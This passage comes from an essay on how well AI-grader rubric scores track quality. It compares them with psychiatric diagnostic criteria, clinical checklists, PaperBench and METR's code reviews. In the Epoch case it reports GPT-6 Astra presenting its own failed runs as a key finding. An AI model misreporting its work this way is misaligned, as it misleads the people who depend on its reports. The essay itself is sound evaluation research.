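| Family studies | Models with high scores on fever also give good advice on related problems, such as dehydration |
| LEAD standard | Doctors see the whole conversation, consult guidelines, learn what happened to the baby and judge the reply without the rubric |

Family studies have the loosest counterpart, because a model's answers are related only through its training. The LEAD counterpart would be expensive, but a few dozen cases could reveal a serious problem. *Into the Unknown* (2026) includes a similar check on AI-written research papers. AI systems had tried to extend a scientist's work. The scientist read three anonymous follow-up papers, and the researchers compared the scientist's judgments with rubrics written before the scientist had seen any of the papers.

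Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, objected that the earlier validators were based on the assumption that disorders are separate from one another. Robins and Guze thought that a disorder running in families was strong evidence of a distinct illness, but continuous traits such as height also run in families. Kendell and Jablensky would call a diagnosis valid only if a natural gap separates it from its neighbors and from health, or if it has a distinct biological definition, as Down's syndrome does. By that test, researchers had shown very few psychiatric diagnoses to be valid.

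Many of the same diagnoses were still useful because they helped clinicians predict the course of an illness and choose a treatment. On this account, a diagnosis is either valid or not, while its usefulness comes in degrees and depends on the user. The concept of schizophrenia, for example, may be invaluable to a psychiatrist but of little help to a geneticist.

The strict notion of validity, which requires a natural gap between categories, does not transfer to rubrics, because there is no reason to expect such a gap between good and bad advice about fever. Psychiatry's attention to how a diagnosis will be used is still relevant, because evidence that a rubric score helps developers choose between models does not show that a hospital can rely on it to approve a single reply.

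Kendell and Jablensky also point out that the DSM-IV definition of schizophrenia predicts outcome well largely because it requires the illness to have lasted some time. The same is probably true of DSM-III, which predicted outcome best among the operational systems in the comparison of nine systems. A rubric can appear valid for a similar reason. If it mostly rewards completeness, and researchers validate it against physicians' ratings of completeness, a close match would not show that the advice helped anyone.

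### Rewriting the items that graders dispute

*Agreement Without Alignment*, an experiment from October 2026, tested whether making graders agree more also brings their verdicts closer to people's. When graders disagree about an item, its wording may be unclear. A rubric author could therefore ask a model to find and rewrite the disputed items, without paying for new human verdicts.

The graders were three Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They worked on three datasets that already had human judgments. SummEval supplied 400 news summaries with expert ratings, HealthBench supplied 1,000 cases with physicians' verdicts, and USR supplied 360 replies from conversations about general topics.

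1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the SummEval and USR rubrics into narrow items. The 34 HealthBench items stayed as they were, for a total of 75.
2. The five graders marked every item on about a fifth of the data.
3. The editor rewrote the most disputed items, up to five for each quality and never more than half. It saw the graders' explanations and, where possible, added examples that all five had passed or failed.
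4. The graders scored the remaining data with the old and new wording.

The editor rewrote 23 items in this way. As a control, it also rewrote 23 items drawn at random from those it had not selected. The table shows the effect of rewriting the disputed items, with 95% confidence intervals. Agreement among graders is measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement with people is measured by Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and a rank correlation for USR.

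| Dataset | Change in agreement among graders | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

The researchers had decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. Only SummEval met both conditions, with alpha rising from 0.58 to 0.65. Rewriting random items produced almost none of that gain, so the disputes had shown where the wording was unclear. But agreement with the experts stayed at about 0.50, and the interval makes an improvement of more than about 0.02 unlikely. The apparent fall on HealthBench was not significant after correcting for nine comparisons.

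The likely explanation is that an editor without human verdicts cannot know which reading of an item people intended. Suppose graders dispute whether "fairly soon" satisfies the fever rubric. The editor could end the dispute by accepting any advice to see a doctor, or by requiring care within the hour. Either version would make the graders agree, but the children's doctor would endorse only one. On SummEval, the extra agreement did not support the assumption that shared verdicts are right.

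Random rewrites produced slightly better agreement with people than targeted ones on all three datasets, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The null results on the other two datasets are less informative. On HealthBench the editor changed only 5 of the 34 items, which affected 15% of the test cases, and none of those 5 had examples. The main finding therefore rests on one set of news summaries. The editor also came from the same model family as three of the five graders, which may have made those three especially likely to interpret its wording the same way.

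In a preliminary check, two graders agreed on a clearly wrong score. One HealthBench item is met only if the answer does *not* ask follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both marked it as met for an answer that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Haiku wrote in its explanation that the answer failed the item, then marked it as met.

*Agreement Without Alignment* cites one result in the other direction. A system called CalibratedRubric deletes items graders disagree on instead of rewriting them, and this raised agreement with human verdicts on another test. The two results are compatible because deleting an item that graders mark almost at random removes noise, whereas rewriting it commits all the graders to one reading, which may be wrong. Disagreement among graders is an easy way to find unclear items, but a person still has to decide what those items mean.

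### Physicians' scores on LiveMedBench

Some evidence favors rubrics over a single overall score. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a medical test built from 2,756 real cases on online forums where verified physicians answer questions. A small model turned the physicians' replies into 16,702 rubric items. Two physicians scored AI answers to a sample of 50 cases, and GPT-4.1 scored the same answers twice, once item by item and once with a single score for general quality.

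The item-by-item rubric scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the physicians' average, compared with 0.26 for the overall scores. With only 50 cases, the plausible ranges are wide, roughly 0.31 to 0.71 for the rubric scores and −0.02 to 0.50 for the overall scores. According to Yan and colleagues, the overall grader gave higher scores to long answers and overly high scores to some answers with dangerous errors, such as overlooking a reason not to use a drug. The rubric grader gave those dangerous answers zero.

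The physicians also seem to have used the same rubric, since their instructions were to judge the answers against its items. If so, they did the same task as the rubric grader, and the overall grader did a different one. The study is then good evidence that GPT-4.1 applies the items somewhat as physicians do. Its macro F1 against the physicians was 0.76, compared with 0.89 between the two physicians. But the study cannot show whether the items describe good answers, because nobody asked the physicians to judge the answers overall without the rubric.

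The physicians reviewed the items and approved 96% and 91% of them as accurate and relevant, so outright bad items are unlikely. But the rubrics may still omit a lot, because each one came from the replies in a single forum discussion. A model that gave sound advice the forum physicians had not thought of would get no credit for it. A comparison with independent human rankings would be more convincing. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports such a comparison for agents' work. Grading with task-specific rubrics matched human rankings better than grading with a fixed prompt, but still disagreed with people on several tasks.

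### Answers that cover an item and get it wrong

An answer can meet a rubric item and still be wrong. Item C of the fever rubric requires an explanation of how to take the baby's temperature. An answer that tells the parent to feel the baby's forehead explains a method, though a poor one, so two graders might both mark the item as met.

*ExpertLongBench* (2025) found this kind of weakness in 11 models. The benchmark contains 1,050 examples of long professional writing from 11 tasks in 9 fields, and experts designed and checked a rubric for each task. The models often produced text that looked like what the rubric required but was inaccurate. The grading system can detect this because it compares an answer's content under each rubric item with that of a reference answer. For item C, it would compare the forehead method with a doctor's instructions for using a thermometer.

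This comparison makes the items stricter without adding new ones. It also makes the score depend on the reference answer, so a grader might reject an equally good method that the doctor did not mention. The finding does not show how strongly coverage and accuracy are related across answers, but it is a reason to doubt rubrics that reward coverage alone.

Models may also find the least important items the easiest. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ismail and colleagues in which clinicians wrote 184 weighted items for five deliberately difficult cases. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes items but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones. Counting the items without their weights would have made the answers look much better than they were. Five cases are too few to estimate how common this is in ordinary medical questions.

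### Korean essays and the items that are easy to score

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) shows how a few easily scored items can account for much of a total score. It analyzes the scores that three university students of Korean language and literature gave to 30 argumentative essays, six written by school students and 24 by four AI models. The rubric had 16 items worth 100 points in total.

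The AI essays averaged 71.8 points and the student essays 53.4, a gap of 18.35. Every reader ranked every model above the students. The table shows the items that most widened or narrowed the gap.

| Item | Maximum | Students | AI models | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Formal style suited to an essay | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
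| Complete paragraph structure | 5 | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |

Spelling and formal style together accounted for 8.19 points, or 44.7%, of the models' lead. All 72 ratings of AI essays had full marks for spelling, and 70 had full marks for style. The models would still have led by about 10 points without these two items, because they also did better on structure and evidence.

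The readers agreed well on the total score, with an intraclass correlation of 0.82 for their average. The correlation was 0.41 for creative content, 0.36 for creative expression and 0.23 for natural phrasing, and all three could plausibly be zero. One reader thought every model wrote more natural Korean than the students, and another thought the opposite. By the formula for reliability, the readers' average for natural phrasing could not have a correlation above 0.48 with any other measure.

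Deleting disputed items is harder to justify when it changes the results and what the rubric rewards. Removing natural phrasing and both creativity items would have increased the models' lead from 18.35 points to 23.34, and the rubric would no longer have rewarded originality. Readers can disagree about an item because it is badly worded or because it concerns something hard to judge. The creativity items may have had both problems, since the scale for creative content described only the scores 0 and 10.

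The weights also reflect a choice about what matters, since half the points were for expression, compared with 10 of 45 in the official Korean framework on which the readers based their rubric. The study included only two student essays for each school level. The readers also built the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set were AI-written, and they guessed the source of each new essay as they scored it. Their opinions about AI writing may therefore have influenced the scores.

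### Expert writing that scored below a model's

In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Meta researchers, AI graders seemed to prefer worse text. The researchers took published computer science papers that they considered high in quality and removed one section from each, such as the introduction. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then wrote a replacement of similar length, and both models also served as graders.

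When asked which version was better, graders chose the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the grader. When they used a rubric that GPT-5.6 had written for each section, the model's version scored higher every time. The rubrics made the results completely consistent, but if the experts' sections were better, all of those results were wrong.

The researchers found a plausible reason in the rubrics, which listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. This rewarded introductions that summarized the entire paper, and experts lost points because they deliberately leave most of that out. Each item was reasonable on its own, but together the items described a poor introduction, which is evidence against the premise that they describe good answers.

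Li and colleagues then revised the instructions for writing rubrics, over several rounds, to make the experts' sections score higher. On papers they had not used for the revision, the average gap went from 4.2 points in the model's favor to 2.8 in the experts' favor. The revised rubrics had fewer requirements specific to the paper and gave more credit for selection, economy and keeping to the section's purpose.

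This method assumes that the published section is better, which the researchers did not check with independent readers. A rubric optimized to favor human text could also end up rewarding human habits that have little to do with quality, although the instructions warned against this. The improvement also did not carry over to every grader. In a later test with GPT-5.6 as the grader, eight of ten models still scored above the experts under one of the three revised rubrics.

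In the study's blind comparisons, the researchers preferred a model trained with the new rubrics to the same model without that training, by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that these 38 judgments are the only human evidence for the claim of a solution. They suggest that the new rubrics reward something readers like, but they do not establish that the original graders were wrong about the experts.

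*on slop 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small test of whether an AI grader's preferences match a human's. The poster compared human text with a model's rewritten version without knowing which was which, and preferred the human text in 90% of cases. An AI grader preferred it in 5%. The blinding strengthens the result, but one person's taste is limited evidence, and the grader gave an overall verdict instead of using a rubric.

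Both results cast doubt on the common practice of checking a rubric with other AI graders. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) notes that a model's score on a rubric is bound to rise when developers train the model on that rubric. The researchers therefore had two other AI models score the trained model's answers without the rubric, using a correct answer as a reference. This check can reveal whether the model has learned quirks of one rubric or grader, but it can't reveal a bias that most AI graders share, such as favoring broad, polished text.

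### Checklists in clinical examinations

Medical educators ran into a similar problem with human experts in the 1990s. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, a medical student moves between stations and interviews actors who play patients. An examiner can mark off a checklist of questions the student should ask, or give a global rating, an overall judgment on a scale. Checklists seemed fairer because they left less to the examiner's opinion.

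In *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (1999), Hodges, Regehr and colleagues compared checklist scores with global ratings for 14 medical students, 14 family medicine residents and 14 practicing family physicians. Each interviewed two actors for 15 minutes. The practicing physicians received the highest global ratings and the lowest checklist scores.

One explanation is that experts ask fewer questions. A physician who suspects depression after two minutes goes straight to the questions that would confirm or rule it out, while a student works through a memorized list and gets a point for each item. A checklist can therefore measure thoroughness accurately and still rank people in the wrong order. Experts likewise lost points on the rubrics for paper sections because of what they left out.

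But the study also gives a reason to be cautious about the global ratings. The three groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they diagnosed the actors' conditions, so neither method's ranking matched diagnostic accuracy. The examiners may have been responding to a confident manner that comes with age, which is pleasant for patients but not necessarily a sign of better medicine.

Other research has found strengths in both global ratings and checklists. *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Checklists and Global Rating Scales for Assessing Performance on an OSCE-Format Examination* (Regehr and colleagues, 1998) found that experts' global ratings were more consistent between stations than checklists and had better evidence of validity. Giving the examiners a checklist as well did not improve their ratings. *A Systematic Review of Validity Evidence for Checklists versus Global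 Rating Scales in Simulation-Based Assessment* (Ilgen and colleagues, 2015) covered 45 studies and found that examiners agreed about equally well with either method. Checklists distinguished between levels of training better than earlier work had suggested. Global ratings were still more consistent between stations and could be used for many tasks, whereas each task needed its own checklist.

Experts sometimes score lower on checklists, but not consistently. This probably depends on whether the items give credit for asking every reasonable question or only those that affect the diagnosis. The favorable results for global ratings also came from examiners who knew the work well, and those results do not justify replacing a rubric with an AI model's overall verdict. The graders in Meta's study also gave overall verdicts, and they usually preferred the models' sections to the experts'.

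## Whether rubric scores track the usefulness of work done by agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task with tools such as a code editor, a command line and a web browser. After several hours it may leave dozens of files, a log of every command it ran and a written report. Two people grading a chatbot's answer can both read all of it, but few graders can read an agent's whole record. This brings back information variance, where graders disagree because they have seen different evidence.

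Suppose a health service gives an agent 20,000 phone records and asks how often a call about a feverish baby led to a hospital visit. The rubric includes the item "The analysis covers all valid records." Ana marks the item as met because the final report says the analysis covers them all. Ben opens the log, finds that the program skipped 3,000 records with an unusual date format, and marks the item as not met. Both used the same rule and neither misread anything, but they checked different evidence.

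### Choosing what to open

Clinicians who read the same interview transcript all have the same evidence, but a clinician who conducts the interview has to decide what to ask and may miss a symptom that nobody mentions.

A grader of agent work is somewhere between the two. The record of the agent's work is fixed, so Ben can show Ana the line in the log, whereas a patient may answer a second interviewer differently. But Ana still has to choose which files to open, and she will probably base that choice on the agent's own report. If the report doesn't mention the skipped records, she has no reason to look for them.

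Two graders can check whether missing information caused their dispute by each reading the files the other opened and marking the item again. If they now agree, the missing information was the cause. The rubric author can prevent such disputes by naming the file in the item, as in "The log shows that the program loaded all 20,000 records." But graders who open only the named files will miss problems the author did not expect.

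### Steps, results and the final report

Items for agent work can check three different things, and an agent can satisfy any one of them without the others.

| What the item checks | Example | Where the evidence is | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step | The program converts every age to weeks | Source code | The program never ran |
| A result | The output gives a hospital rate for each age group | Output files | The rates come from faulty data |
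| The report | The report states the rate for babies under three months | Final report | The number differs from the output |

An early error can make later items almost meaningless. Suppose the records give ages in weeks and the agent reads them as months. The rubric has ten equally weighted items. One requires the correct ages, and six others depend on them. If the agent does everything else properly, it scores 9/10 when graders judge each item separately, but 3/10 when they also fail the six items that depend on the ages.

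Either score can be useful. A developer can see from the 9/10 that correcting one line and rerunning the program might repair the whole analysis. The 3/10 is closer to how useful the report is to the health service, which would draw the wrong conclusions about its youngest patients. The rubric author has to say which rule applies, because otherwise each grader will choose their own.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader who read only the report could have given it credit for that finding. *Xpertbench* (2026), ByteDance's test of long professional tasks, reports a similar pattern in written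 work, where an early conceptual mistake often made all the later reasoning unusable.

### PaperBench

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from a leading 2024 conference. Each paper's rubric is a tree that divides the replication into smaller and smaller requirements, and the judge marks the smallest ones, called leaves. There are 8,316 leaves, or about 416 per paper. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors.

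1. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications, but not the rubric or the original code. It has to write all the code itself, plus a script that runs everything.
2. The test system copies the agent's work to a fresh computer and runs the script. This helps the judge distinguish real results from numbers the agent typed in.
3. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, marks each leaf as passed or failed.
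4. A program calculates each branch's score as the weighted average of the parts below it, up to a single score for the paper.

A leaf's share of the final score is its relative weight multiplied by the relative weight of each branch above it. If a branch has 2 of the 5 points at its level, and a leaf has 1 of the 4 points within that branch, the leaf is worth 2/5 × 1/4, or 10% of the total.

The judge reads different files for each type of leaf.

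| Type of leaf | What it requires | What the judge can read |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code appears to implement a method correctly | Documentation, source code and the script |
| Execution | A particular experiment ran | The same files and the log |
| Result match | The results support a finding in the paper | Documentation, the script, the log and output files, but not the source code |

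These rules give every judge access to the same kinds of evidence, which should reduce information variance but does not eliminate it. A submission is often too long for the judge to read at once, so the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. Another judge, or the same judge in another run, might choose a different ten.

To measure the judge's accuracy, the researchers graded partial replications of five papers by hand. Compared with their grades, the judge's verdicts on the leaves had an F1 score of 0.83, while random guessing scored 0.49. About one verdict in six was wrong. Many of these errors should cancel out over hundreds of leaves, unless the judge is consistently too strict or too lenient. Grading one submission cost about $66, whereas an expert would have needed tens of hours.

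A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, keeps only the rubric's code development leaves and never runs the code. With the same agent design, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full test. The correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was only 0.48, so each accounts for about 23% of the variation in the other (0.48²). Code that looks right to the judge is evidently weak evidence that the replication works.

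The best agent in the main 2025 comparison, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, the best attempts by people who had or were studying for a machine learning PhD averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores don't show what agents can do today. Researchers continued to use the rubrics, but sometimes used only part of the test. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a small subset of Code-Dev with o3-mini as the judge, so it did not measure whether the code reproduced any results.

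### Where item grading agreed with experts

PaperBench is the best evidence here that an AI judge can apply detailed items to agents' files much as experts do. Each item is narrow enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes, and one of the original researchers approved the list. But Starace and colleagues only compared verdicts on individual items, and did not ask researchers whether they could build on a high-scoring replication.

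*Xpertbench* compared its AI grader's preferences with those of experts. Most of its tasks have 15 to 40 weighted items, and the grader is given one answer that an expert has already marked, with reasons. The share of comparisons on which the grader agreed with the expert was 52 percentage points higher than the share on which it disagreed. That means 76% agreement if there were no ties, and less if there were. Even at 76%, the grader is useful but far from interchangeable with an expert.

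*RubricsTree* reported the closest match with experts' scores on whole answers, using yes-or-no items to grade agents' health advice. Experts can read that advice from beginning to end, as they can the written responses in *Xpertbench*. Neither paper's results show that graders would do as well if they had to find the evidence in a long record.

### Code that passes its tests

A software test is an item that leaves the grader no discretion. A program runs the agent's code and checks whether it produces the required output. Except for the occasional unstable test, the same code always gets the same verdict, so there is no observer variance. Removing disagreement is not enough, however, to make tests an ideal measure of useful code.

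The nonprofit evaluator METR checked this twice by reviewing pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the people who run a project, called maintainers, can accept (merge) or reject. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and judged none ready to merge.

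| Problem | Failed the tests (11 pull requests) | Passed the tests (4 pull requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The test results matched the reviewers' judgments of whether the core function worked on 14 of the 15 pull requests (kappa = 0.81). The tests therefore measured what they were meant to, but maintainers need more than a working core function. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes, on average, to finish a pull request that had passed the tests. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task.

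These numbers are small, and the reviewers probably knew which code had passed, because they also checked those runs for cheating. Their review was a short rubric with five yes-or-no items, all of which had to be met, so the study is evidence against relying on tests alone but not against itemized grading.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger study and used real maintainers. It examines SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that tests whether AI-written code fixes real software problems. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI pull requests, covering 95 problems and five models. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they made an overall decision to accept it or request changes.

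The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. METR adjusted for this baseline by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would have an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

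Some rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the software. Others worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models. The gap was similar when METR counted any change that was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

The 68% baseline is also a reason for caution about holistic judgment, because maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. Some standards may have changed since then, and the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks, but personal taste probably mattered too. They rated the human changes as about 90% complete on average, so many of the rejections must have been over fairly small matters. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for one project to 43 for another. Only one maintainer represented the project with the largest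 gap, so that gap may partly reflect that person's strictness.

Failing a test was much more informative than passing one. In a small check of code that had failed, maintainers found a valid solution for only 1 of 27 problems. METR did not choose these cases at random, but the result suggests that tests work well as a minimum requirement. A rubric author could require code to pass the tests and then use other items to judge whether it is readable and fits the project.

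METR cautions that the agents had one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review. The gap therefore does not show that the models could not write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a different benchmark because SWE-bench Verified was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems or solutions during training.

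### Work graded by a staff standard

Epoch AI tested newer models on tasks that its own employees do, such as designing graphics and planning research. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October round. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the rubric items that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

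A model that scores 65% has not necessarily done 65% of the job, as Hong, Burnham and Bye point out, because the items it met may have been the easy ones and a person still has to find and correct each mistake. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still designed a chart that was too crowded to read easily. On these tasks, only a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the work over to a model. Epoch has partly handed over the making of basic charts, and it removed that task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try.

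In the next round, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2 (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), although the two models nearly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task.

The study is evidence about benchmark scores in general, because a combined index can conceal differences that matter for a particular job, but it is only indirect evidence about rubrics. Epoch's hand-graded scores were rubric scores, so the study compares an index with a rubric, not a rubric with an independent measure of usefulness. If anything, it supports rubrics that experienced staff write and apply to their own work. The exact gap also deserves some caution, because the 11 tasks all come from one organization and failing one completely lowers the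 average by 9 points.

### Whether errors multiply

Some researchers argue that evaluations of agents are even less trustworthy than their separate weaknesses suggest. In August 2026, Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposed that errors compound across three stages. The tasks may not represent the ability of interest, simulated users may not behave like real ones, and the grader may be wrong. If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the validity of each stage, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

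V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

With values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the total would be at most 0.42.

Caban's most reliable data are about which measures of agreement researchers report. Of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 reported none that corrected for chance. Caban and three AI models agreed well about which measure each paper used (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.83). They agreed less about whether the measure was missing, unsuitable or incomplete (alpha = 0.55), so the broader claim that this was true of about 80% of the papers is less secure. The four raters' estimates ranged from 61% to 84%. Caban also chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so these proportions don't describe the whole field.

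Caban calls the multiplication a conceptual model and did not calculate a total for any of the five benchmark setups in the paper. Three of the four benchmarks in those setups use fixed rules such as software tests, so there is no second grader whose agreement could supply V₃, though a fixed rule can still be wrong every time.

The formula also assumes the failures are independent. Suppose each of the three values is the share of 100 test cases that one stage handles correctly, so the stages fail on 30, 20 and 25 cases.

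| How the failures fall | Cases with no failure |
|---|---|
| Independently | 42 |
| On the same cases as far as possible | 70 |
| Never on the same case | 25 |

Caban warns that models from the same company may share biases, which would make the estimates too optimistic. But shared weaknesses can also make failures fall on the same cases, which leaves more of the other cases without failures, so the product is not a true upper limit.

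The three values also measure different kinds of things, so their product is hard to interpret. V₃ is meant to be an agreement coefficient such as kappa, and a kappa of 0.50 does not mean that half the verdicts are valid. Caban derives a V₁ of 0.59 for SWE-bench from a finding that additional tests changed 41% of a leaderboard. This is a good reason to distrust the rankings, but it does not mean that 41% of the tasks were faulty.

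An evaluator can avoid these assumptions by asking the intended users to judge a sample of finished work, as METR did with maintainers. For the analysis of phone records, the health service could check 30 reports against the original data and decide which ones it would act on. Comparing those decisions with the rubric scores would reflect the errors from every stage, however they combine.

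## Criteria as signs of quality or as its definition

If a health service rejects an agent's report that met every rubric item, the rubric could be called wrong about that report only if good work requires more than meeting the items. Psychiatrists have had the same argument about diagnosis. Kendler (2017), in *DSM disorders and their criteria*, contrasts two views of diagnostic criteria. On the indexical view, criteria are fallible signs of a disorder, and the disorder is a tentative idea about what is wrong with the patient. On the constitutive view, the criteria define the disorder, so having it just means meeting them.

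Suppose 1,000 people visit a clinic and 200 of them have depression. Of those 200, 160 meet the criteria, and so do 80 of the other 800. On the indexical view, the criteria miss 40 people and wrongly include 80. On the constitutive view, the 240 people who meet the criteria are the ones who have depression, so the criteria cannot be wrong, although a clinician could still miscount a patient's symptoms.

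### Operationalism

Kendler traces the constitutive view to operationalism, which the physicist Percy Bridgman set out in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). Bridgman held that a concept means no more than the operations people perform to apply it. Length, for example, is what someone finds by laying a ruler end to end. Nobody can measure the distance to a star that way, so on this theory astronomers use a different concept with the same name.

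Suppose depression is defined by the operation used to diagnose it, which is counting symptoms. It would then be a contradiction to say that a patient meets the criteria but does not have depression. It would also make no sense to claim that a revised list identifies depression better, because a new list would define a new disorder.

Kendler finds this implausible, and clinical experience supports him. Aboraya and colleagues write that many patients have serious depressive symptoms that need treatment but do not fit the official criteria. A strict operationalist would have to say that these patients do not have depression, while most clinicians would more naturally say that the criteria had missed them.

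### Kendler's case for the indexical view

Kendler's first premise is that DSM-III's criteria are a selection from a larger pool of possible symptoms. His earlier article *The Phenomenology of Major Depression* (2016) shows how much larger the pool was for depression. It compares the DSM-5 criteria with 19 textbooks published between 1899 and 1956, which described 18 kinds of symptom. The main criteria cover ten of them well and two partly. Another appears only in the criteria for the "melancholic" label, and five do not appear at all.

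| Symptom | Textbooks that describe it | In the DSM-5 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, quiet or hesitant speech | 17 of 19 | No |
| Other physical signs, such as constipation or a stooped posture | 17 | No |
| Loss of will or initiative | 15 | No |
| Anxiety | 14 | No |
| Feeling that oneself or the world is unreal | 12 | No |
| Poor appetite | 10 | Yes |
| Fatigue | 8 | Yes |

People who write diagnostic criteria want a short list of symptoms that clinicians can assess quickly and that distinguish one disorder from another. Anxiety is common in depression but also in many other disorders, so it does little to distinguish depression from them. A sense of unreality is subtle and takes time to assess. These are good reasons to leave a symptom off a checklist, but the symptom may still be important to the illness.

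The count is limited because many of the textbook authors treated severely ill hospital patients and Kendler sorted the descriptions alone. Choosing criteria from a pool also doesn't prove that they are only signs, because people who write definitions choose too. For example, lawmakers could have set the age of adulthood at 17 or 20, but where they set it at 18, a person of 18 is legally an adult.

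Kendler's second premise, that revisions of the manual assume a disorder beyond the list, answers that objection. For example, the 1987 criteria for generalized anxiety disorder listed 18 symptoms that may accompany the worry, and DSM-IV reduced them to six. *The empirical basis of generalized anxiety disorder* (1994) attributes the cut to research that found a set of physical symptoms unlike those of other anxiety disorders. Brown, Di Nardo and colleagues report that DSM-IV also began to require that the person cannot control the worry, because evidence suggested that this separates the disorder from ordinary worry. Both changes were attempts to describe the same disorder more accurately, which would have been impossible if the 1987 list had defined the disorder.

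In *Generalizability of DSM-III-R generalized anxiety disorders to proposed DSM-IV criteria*, Abel and Borkovec (1995) found that all 40 people they examined who had the disorder under the 1987 criteria also met the proposed ones. That is reassuring, but their comparison group was 36 people without anxiety, so the study could not show how many moderately anxious people would meet the new criteria but not the old ones. Some continuity is also unsurprising because the new symptom list was a shortened version of the old one.

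Both sides in a dispute over grief also assumed that the criteria for depression are signs of the illness rather than its definition. DSM-IV generally ruled out major depression in the first two months after a bereavement. Nesse and Stein (2012), in *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology*, recount that some researchers wanted to extend that exception to other terrible events, while Kendler and others wanted to abolish it. They were arguing about which grieving people are ill, and the existing list would already have settled that if it were the definition.

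The third premise is an analogy with other measures. Psychiatrists do not think a score on a personality questionnaire is the personality itself. Kendler's earlier article makes the same point about the Apgar score, which rates a newborn's heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and color. The score predicts survival well, but nobody thinks being healthy just means having a high score. The analogy is weaker for depression, because doctors can check a newborn's health in other ways but have no comparable test for depression.

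Finally, Kendler cites studies in which symptoms outside the DSM list performed about as well for major depression as those on it. This is hard to explain on the constitutive view, because symptoms outside a definition should not perform as well as those within it.

An intermediate view is that the criteria for depression could serve as a provisional definition until something better comes along. Early thermometers similarly measured temperature while helping physicists work out what temperature was, and doctors both define and diagnose migraine by the number, length and quality of the headaches. But anyone who calls the definition provisional accepts Kendler's main point that the list of criteria can be wrong.

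### Reification

*The diagnosis of mental disorders* (Hyman, 2010) argues that the DSM was reified, meaning that a working idea came to be treated as an established thing. Psychiatrists needed reliable diagnoses when they knew too little to produce valid ones. The criteria they wrote came to dominate clinical practice, research and even law, which made it harder to notice evidence for better categories.

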